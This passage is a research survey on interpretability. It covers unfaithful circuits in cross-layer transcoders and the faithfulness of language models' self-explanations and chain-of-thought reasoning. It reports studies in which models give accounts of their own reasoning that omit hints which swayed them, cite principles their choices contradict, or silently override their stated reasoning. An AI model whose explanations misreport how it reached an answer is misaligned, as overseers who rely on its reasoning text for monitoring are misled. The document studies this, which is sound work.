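The note is explicitly preliminary and describes two problems. A transcoder could match the Jacobian artificially by using barely active features with large weights, since these change the Jacobian a lot while adding little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for the active feature and nine weak ones for the others. The weak components are side effects, and a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would copy them too.

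Like Integrated Gradients, the Jacobian depends only on the function a layer computes, so it cannot distinguish layers that compute the same function by different steps, as programs A and B do. Matching Jacobians makes the transcoder a better copy of the layer's function, especially near the training data, but cannot show which steps inside the layer compute that function.

### A two-step calculation in one step

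A cross-layer transcoder can also get the connections between layers wrong. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

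The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, and h is also 1. The other two neurons receive −3 and return 0. The second layer computes i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the answer is true. If c were 1 instead, c and d would be equal, h would be 0 and i would be ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the correct values for both layers at once. The other four activated in cases where one of the XORs is false. In effect, the transcoder had learned a lookup table from a, b, c and d to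 the answer.

A graph made from this transcoder would have arrows to i from the inputs but none from e or h, so it would wrongly imply that changing e in the original network has no effect on i. If an experimenter sets e to 0 after the first layer has run on the example input, the original network computes i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and the answer changes from true to false.

This transcoder's values are all correct but the connections between them are wrong, and several common standards would not reveal this. Explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, depends on whether an explanation's intermediate results match the network's activations at every layer, and this transcoder's do, on every possible input. Researchers also rate attribution graphs by their *replacement score*, the share of the influence from prompt to output that passes only through features, not error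 terms. This transcoder's error terms are all zero, so its score would be a perfect 1.

### How the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for cross-layer transcoders is

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where the norm is the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined end to end into one long vector. Suppose every active feature has an activation of 1 and every output vector has a length of 1. Two features that write to one layer each have a combined length of 2. One feature that writes to both layers has a length of only √2, or about 1.41. For N layers, the comparison is between N and √N.

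The tanh function levels off for large values, which further reduces the penalty for the extra output vector. If c is 1, the penalty is 1.52 for two separate features and 0.89 for the shared one (before multiplying by λ). Other methods limit only the number of active features, so extra output vectors add no penalty. A first-layer feature that is already active can therefore produce a later layer's output with little added penalty.

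A shortcut usually needs more features in total. With ten XORs instead of two, a lookup table would need 1,024 entries for the true cases, while the two-step method would need only 21 neurons. But the sparsity penalty applies only to active features, and few entries in a large table are active at once. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be impossible for inputs as varied as language, in which case a transcoder would have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

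### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence from language models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers, so the difference is unlikely to come from GPT-2's own activations.

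They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution to the top output token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily through the model. Other researchers had trained these transcoders, which may also have differed in ways unrelated to cross-layer features.

The two graphs can support different theories of what a model does. The standard MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph for "sell" contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggested that Gemma combines general grammar with some memorised text. These features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made Gemma write "selling" instead. Lange and colleagues found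 no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that Gemma had simply memorised the phrase. The suppression experiment is good evidence that the verb features can affect Gemma's choice of words, but it doesn't settle which graph is right, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma may really use a lookup table here.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in the Copenhagen example. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, while the cross-layer graph did not. They write that if these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

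Results from a newer method are more mixed. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B that activates 360 features per token and learns how to divide them among the layers. An equal split would give each layer 10. Layer 3 received 13.8, although its output is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.90. Zhuo and colleagues consider this consistent with Lange and colleagues' point that early features can write to later layers, which takes fewer active features. But layer 16, in the middle of the model, where reconstruction is hardest, received the most, 14.4, so the active features were not concentrated in the first layers as they had been in GPT-2.

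### Whether a hidden mismatch matters

A commenter on Lange and colleagues' work cared about unfaithfulness only if it led a circuit to make wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing whether the transcoder still matched the XOR network on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues liked the test but did not accept it as a definition of faithfulness, because two models can produce the same outputs by different computations. One could multiply by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and both would be right for all numbers, including unfamiliar ones.

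The commenter's standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs. It tests a model-agnostic claim, and Olah's memorising feature would fail it. But people also use circuits to predict the effect of changing something inside a model. Predictions based on the lookup table about setting e to 0 are wrong, and would be wrong even if the table gave the right answer for every input. Someone who wants to know whether a model works through a problem's intermediate steps or recalls the answer also needs a model-based claim.

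### What matching every layer rules out

Training a transcoder to match each layer's output, and not just the model's final output, limits how far its computation can diverge from the model's. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms sort a list correctly, but if two of them have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm.

The comparison works fairly well for per-layer transcoders. Each must compute its layer's output from that layer's input with a single set of features, so it cannot use a result computed by an earlier transcoder feature. In the XOR example, the per-layer transcoder's second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the original network does. Training did not guarantee this, because the residual connection also carries a, b, c and d to the second layer, and a transcoder could have computed i directly from them.

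A cross-layer transcoder must match the same values but can produce them in more ways, because the second layer's output can come from features that read the first layer's input. It is like an algorithm that has the right contents in memory after each step but computed the later contents at the start. However, per-layer transcoders are not clearly more faithful in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the 18-layer model, the two kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of the effects about equally well.

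### Later remedies and tests

Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths of the individual output vectors, so that the penalty for writing to N layers would be about N instead of √N. They had not tried this, but another commenter had, on Qwen 3 models, and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts.

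They also describe a test for whether a feature that spans two layers is legitimate. The experimenter blocks the first layer's result from reaching the second in the original model. If the behaviour survives, the layers may both be adding to the same feature, and one cross-layer feature is a fair description. If it doesn't, as in the XOR network, the second layer was using the first layer's result, and the explanation should include that step.

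Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, changed the substitute itself. The Jacobian of a transcoder with k active features has a rank of at most k, meaning that the output can respond to small changes in at most k independent ways. At Olah's point p, for example, the memorising feature has a rank of 1 where the original layer has 3. Lindsey and colleagues replaced features with small linear transformations that switch on and off:

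$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Here φ determines how strongly transformation t is active, and the matrices U and V define what it does. Each transformation had a rank between 32 and 512. With the same number of active units, this method's Jacobians were much closer to the original layer's than a transcoder's were. Larger transcoders did worse on this measure. The results are preliminary. It is also often harder to say what a transformation does than what a feature represents.

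Two studies from October 2026 compared transcoder features with a model's own neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer are active at a time, so they knew which neurons a transcoder should recover. They gave a transcoder the same number of features and the same limit on how many could be active. Its normalised error was 0.01, but the output vector of a true neuron had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with that of the closest transcoder feature. This average weights all neurons equally, while the error depends mostly on neurons that are often active, so those neurons may have matched better than the average suggests. Still, a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly without recovering all its neurons.

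*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for larger models and found that some features closely matched a single neuron in both their input and output weights. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the original layer's. The neuron-like features alone also gave about 0.3, and the remaining features gave only about 0.05. A similarity well below 1 is partly expected, given the limit on rank and Olah's argument that a perfect match would copy side effects, but neither explains why nearly all the agreement came from neuron-like features. Features that were not neuron-like were also less likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

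They also tried keeping only a layer's most active neurons and adjusting the result with a trained linear map. The model's next-token predictions stayed closer to the original's with these substitutes than with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately. In a preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most strongly to later layers were the least like neurons.

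## Explanations that language models write about themselves

Chatbots can explain their own answers in ordinary language. These explanations often read as model-based claims, because the model writes as if it were reporting the steps it took. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared one such explanation with the activations of the model that wrote it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

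Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Their attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" had two parallel pathways:

- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds "the sum is near 92".
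- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds "the sum ends in 5".

The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got this, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. The account is partly right, because the model does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but the graph shows it estimating the total rather than carrying the 1.

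The schoolbook account works well as a guide to behaviour, because following it correctly predicts the model's answer to every sum the model gets right. If the graph is correct, however, the account fails as a model-based claim, because it does not describe how the model computes those answers.

The graph needs checking, because cross-layer transcoders can learn lookup tables that the original model doesn't use. Lindsey and colleagues found the last-digit feature unexpectedly active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model can find the volume's year by adding 36 to 59. They replaced this feature in the original model with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as 9 + 9 = 18 would suggest. This is good evidence that the last-digit pathway is real, but it doesn't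 test the rough-size pathway. The paper's examples are also successes, and the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

Other models may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and intervening on them changed the predicted digit at the chosen position. Treating each digit separately is closer to the schoolbook method, so the same self-description could be more accurate for one model than another.

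Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through changes to its weights that improve its answers. The method it describes may therefore differ from the one it uses.

### Explanations after the answer and reasoning before it

Claude explained the sum after writing "95", so the explanation could not have caused the answer. Text that a model writes before its answer, often called a *chain of thought*, can affect the answer because a decoder reads that text as input when producing the answer.

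Written reasoning can also make new computations possible. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that one pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it is poorly suited to a search that takes more steps on harder problems. If the model writes down an intermediate result, its next pass can start from that result. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering might then use the carry to compute its answer. If it wrote the same sentence after answering, the sentence could be a false report of how it got the answer.

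The reasoning a model writes before its answer doesn't have to affect that answer. The model can still attend to the question, so it might find the answer directly. Researchers therefore need to test whether the question influences the answer through the reasoning or directly.

Asking for an explanation in the same prompt as the answer can change the answer, so the two can be indirectly linked even when the explanation comes later. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that asking for explanations can affect accuracy, and argues that this makes it hard to separate the decision from its explanation.

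### Consistency between an answer and its explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that common faithfulness tests for self-explanations measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent. The tests alter the prompt or the model's written reasoning and compare the responses, without examining how the network produced them. A model could therefore pass even if it used unrelated parts of its network to answer and to explain.

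Existing tests were run on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows how often three of the models passed five tests of reasoning text on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence implies another.

| Change | Counts as faithful if | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a hint to the prompt | The answer stays the same or the text mentions the hint | 1% | 38% | 100% |
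| Cut the reasoning short | The answer changes | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | The answer changes | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | The answer stays the same | 47% | 71% | 100% |

GPT-2's answers stayed the same after every change, so it got a perfect score wherever the answer was supposed to stay the same and zero wherever it was supposed to change. We can learn little about its explanations from these scores. Which of the two LLaMA models appears more faithful depends on the test.

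Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation:

1. For each token that the model generates, estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of every input token j by hiding many combinations of input tokens.
2. Divide each value by the sum of their sizes, so that long and short outputs are comparable: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ|φᵢ|.
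3. Average these shares over the tokens of the answer to get a list C(P), and over the tokens of the explanation to get a list C(E).
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = 1 - \text{DIV}\big(C(P)\,\|\,C(E)\big)$$

DIV is the cosine distance, so CC-SHAP runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a model labels "film was dull" as negative, and the three words' shares for this answer are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its explanation has two tokens, for which the words' shares are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), averaging (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). CC-SHAP is then 0.34. The score is low because the answer depended mostly on "dull", while the explanation depended mostly on "film".

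CC-SHAP scores were generally close to zero. On e-SNLI, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 for explanations written after the answer. Chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions, but Falcon models showed no clear pattern, and scores showed no clear pattern with model size. CC-SHAP agreed most often with a test that inserts words into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions them. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests, CC-SHAP was also much more stable than the others, because the input words' contributions hardly changed even when the model phrased its explanation differently.

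Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, but say it comes closer to a model's inner workings. The second claim is hard to defend because Shapley values can't distinguish networks that compute the same function by different steps. CC-SHAP therefore measures only behaviour, though in more detail than the other tests. It also shares the problems of deletion tests, because it hides parts of the text.

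They describe similar input contributions to the answer and the explanation as a necessary condition for faithfulness, but this is doubtful too. A loan model might truthfully write "the applicant's name made no difference". The name would then affect the explanation but not the decision, which would lower the score. Conversely, Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 presumably depends on the same digits as its answer, so it could get a high score even though it describes a carry that Claude didn't use.

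### Explanations that help someone predict the model

An explanation can contain true information about a model's behaviour even if it doesn't describe the model's steps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this with 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

Each model answered yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets and explained its answers. For example, a question might describe a patient and ask whether the patient has heart disease. A second model, the observer, was given the question and answer and predicted the first model's answer for another patient, whose record differed in at most two features. The observer made each prediction once with the explanation and once without it. Most of the altered questions came from real records, which avoids the strange inputs that random word changes can produce. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions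 and five observers.

The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Every model's explanations helped, with NSG ranging from 11% to 36.5% and accuracy rising by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG was highest for questions about diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars (6%). Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

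Roughly 5 to 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders reversed, it chose to swerve. Under the stated principle, the car would have continued straight in both cases, so the model's behaviour alone refutes the principle as a general rule for its choices.

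Each explanation was also replaced with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the model's own explanations were more useful than the replacements.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
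| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the difference to "privileged access" to self-knowledge and concludes that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the other model was given only one question and one answer. Someone who could question the first model repeatedly could learn far more about its behaviour, and could ask it the second question directly. A model that gives a lot of weight to cholesterol may also tend to write about cholesterol, even if it has no process that inspects its own steps.

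The differences are also small. Another model's explanation produced 88 to 95% of the gain, although that model had no access to the steps behind the answer. The test therefore supports the model-agnostic claim that these explanations carry information about how the model answers similar questions, but it isn't evidence that the model reached its answer in the way it described. That information is useful to a doctor who wants to know which patients a model would treat differently.

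### Planted hints

The best-known test of whether reasoning written before an answer is faithful uses a planted hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples whose answer was always "A". If a feature changed the model's answer and the reasoning did not mention it, they counted the reasoning as unfaithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of test to newer models trained to write long reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They thought reasoning text was useful for monitoring models, but warned against relying on it alone.

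Comparing answers with and without the hint tests the model-agnostic claim that the hint affects the answer. The test then checks whether the model's text mentions this effect. A failure means the text left out a real influence, but the test doesn't examine how the hint affected the answer.

Deciding whether a text "mentions" a hint can be difficult. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports results for reasoning models using two ways of judging this.

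| Type of hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to an automated pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two judges agree fairly well about the last two types, which *Lie to Me* groups as rule-breaking hints. But for sycophancy hints, one judge found acknowledgement in about half the cases and the other in nearly all. A single overall rate for "faithful reasoning" can therefore depend heavily on the choice of hints and judge.

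### Hints that act through the written reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought is not unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. A short text can't list everything that influenced a decision, so it may be accurate but incomplete.

One study gave hints to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares marking an option. As in earlier work, the explanations often omitted the hint; they did not mention it in at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched to the hinted one. But replacing these explanations with three dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases for one model. In those cases, the explanation had influenced the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

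To measure how much influence passes through the reasoning, they used *causal mediation analysis*. Let x be the original prompt, xₕ the prompt with the hint, c and cₕ the reasoning that the model writes for each, and pₕ the probability of the hinted answer. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

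Suppose a model correctly says that copper conducts heat better than glass. When the prompt includes a hint that a professor thinks the answer is glass, the model writes several sentences in favour of glass, without mentioning the professor, and changes its answer. Suppose also that the probability of "glass" is 0.05 with the original prompt and reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.20. Using the new reasoning without the hint raises it from 0.05 to 0.60, so the indirect effect is 0.55.

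With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. Direct effects were generally larger for metadata, which states the answer outright, and indirect effects were generally larger for the black squares. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning instead made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in metadata.

This is good evidence that reasoning can affect an answer even when it omits what prompted it. In the example, the sentences about glass help cause the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn from them that the model would have chosen copper without the professor's opinion. Someone checking for improper influence needs to know this, so for them the omission is a serious failure.

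The judge that identified which texts mentioned the hint was also weak, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava got similar results when they repeated two of their other tests on texts with no hint words, but some of the texts that the mediation analysis counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

Their other argument is less convincing. They generated 128 responses to each prompt and calculated *faithful@k*, the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If c of n responses mention it, this is

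$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For the professor's hint, the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign that the model's reasoning involves the hint each time but only sometimes mentions it. However, this probability can never fall as k grows. If each response had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would already give 81%. The rise therefore can't distinguish reasoning that the hint always shapes from reasoning that is only occasionally faithful. A user who reads only one response also doesn't benefit if another response mentions the hint.

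### Altering the reasoning

A tester can change the model's reasoning instead of the prompt. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) put flawed reasoning at the start of a model's reasoning section and let the model continue. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law, and they tested 12 open models.

A model must meet two conditions to count as faithful. *Stance consistency* requires its reasoning, explanation and answer to support the same conclusion, unless the output explicitly identifies the flaw in the earlier conclusion. This must hold with and without the inserted text. *Causal influence* requires the inserted text to change the conclusion of either the later reasoning or the answer. Han and colleagues use only cases where the inserted text disagrees with the model's original reasoning.

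Suppose a model normally adds 36 and 59 correctly, and the tester inserts "6 + 9 = 14, so the total is 94". There are three simple ways it could respond:

- It continues from the mistake and answers 94. This is wrong but counts as faithful.
- It accepts 94 in its reasoning but answers 95 without comment. This "silent correction" fails the consistency condition.
- It points out that 6 + 9 is 15 and answers 95. This is consistent, but it fails the influence condition, because the conclusion is the same as it was originally.

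The third response openly gives the reason for rejecting the inserted text, so calling it unfaithful is strange. Most failures, though, occurred because the model became inconsistent after the insertion. Overall, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B did best, with 73% faithful, and gpt-oss-120b was near the bottom at 27.5%. Code and mathematics had the lowest faithfulness rates (24% and 28%), and legal questions had the highest (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that a mistake in code or mathematics has to be corrected before the model can finish, which makes silent corrections more likely.

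Training may also affect faithfulness. Han and colleagues compared versions of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B trained on example responses with versions that also had reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. The extra training lowered the share of faithful outputs from 60% to 46% for MiMo and from 61% to 51% for Olmo. Rewarding the answer does little to encourage reasoning that is consistent with it.

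The inserted text came from another model, OpenAI's o3, so the tested models might never write anything like it themselves. Some failures may therefore show how models handle a strange interruption, a problem that also arises with masked words. Han and colleagues describe their standard as a model-agnostic "behavioral proxy" that tests whether the answer follows from the text in the model's context. They make no claim about activations.

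### Erasing a step from the weights

Deleting a step from the text doesn't delete the information from the model. If the reasoning says that copper conducts heat and a tester removes that sentence, the model may still know it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the weights:

1. The model writes its reasoning, which software splits into sentences.
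2. For one sentence at a time, further training makes its content words less likely. It changes only one matrix in each feed-forward layer, where earlier work suggests that models store facts.
3. The experimenter checks that the sentence has become less likely and that the model still gives the same answers to 20 other questions.
4. The changed model answers the original question directly, without writing any reasoning. If erasing any sentence changes the answer, the reasoning counts as faithful.

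They tested four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer changed, both for their method and for adding a mistake to the written reasoning.

| Model | OpenbookQA: erase a step | OpenbookQA: add a mistake | StrategyQA: erase a step | StrategyQA: add a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 44% | 18% | 31% | 32% |
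| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 69% | 46% | 71% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 36% | 48% | 30% |
| Phi-3 mini | 46% | 38% | 22% | 50% |

Erasing a step changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The changed models kept at least 94.8% of their answers to the other questions, and their scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most about 0.3 points. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing it, so, as with highlighted words, the steps people found convincing were not necessarily the ones that influenced the answer.

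Unlike the other tests, this one intervenes inside the network, so it can support the model-based claim that the answer depends on weights that also make the erased sentence likely. The test doesn't show that the written reasoning caused the answer, because the model writes no reasoning in the final step. It is also limited to questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, which excludes the cases where reasoning makes the most obvious difference.

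The test also does not show that the network follows the written steps in order, because the whole text passes if a single sentence influences the answer. If the method worked on arithmetic, which Tutek and colleagues expect to be harder to erase, removing "6 + 9 = 15" might well change Claude's answer to 36 + 59. The schoolbook explanation would then count as faithful, even though its account of the carry was wrong.

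An unchanged answer is just as hard to interpret, because the erasure may not have worked or the model may have had a second way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds. They also found that answers changed more often when erasure was stronger, with a correlation of 0.935, and took this as a sign that the reasoning was generally faithful. But stronger edits to the weights may also change answers by damaging nearby knowledge. Erasing a true but irrelevant sentence, such as one about copper, would help to tell these explanations apart.

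### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models often sample each token at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers and different explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that this undermines existing tests of faithfulness. The tests rely on the assumption that equal predictions mean equal reasoning, but with random sampling even a single model can make different predictions for the same input. Small changes to the prompt, such as removing a comma, can also change an answer, which makes it hard to tell which inputs are similar enough to compare.

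Random sampling is a serious problem for a test that runs each prompt once. If a model chooses "glass" 30% of the time without a hint, it could answer "copper" without the hint and "glass" with it even if the hint had no effect. The tester has to compare how often the model chooses "glass" over many runs of each prompt, or compare the probabilities directly, as Zaman and Srivastava did in their mediation analysis. Han and colleagues avoided random sampling by always taking the most likely token, although people often use models with sampling switched on.

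Reasoning text complicates the problem because each word becomes part of the input to every later step, so a different word early in the text can lead two runs to reach their answers in different ways. An explanation that is right about one run could therefore be wrong about another. Averaging many runs gives a better account of the model's general behaviour, but not of why it gave a particular answer.

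Random variation in a model's answers also limits how well anyone can predict them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured this limit by asking two models the same questions many times. An observer who always knew the most likely answer could have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Observers given the models' explanations reached 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had other causes.
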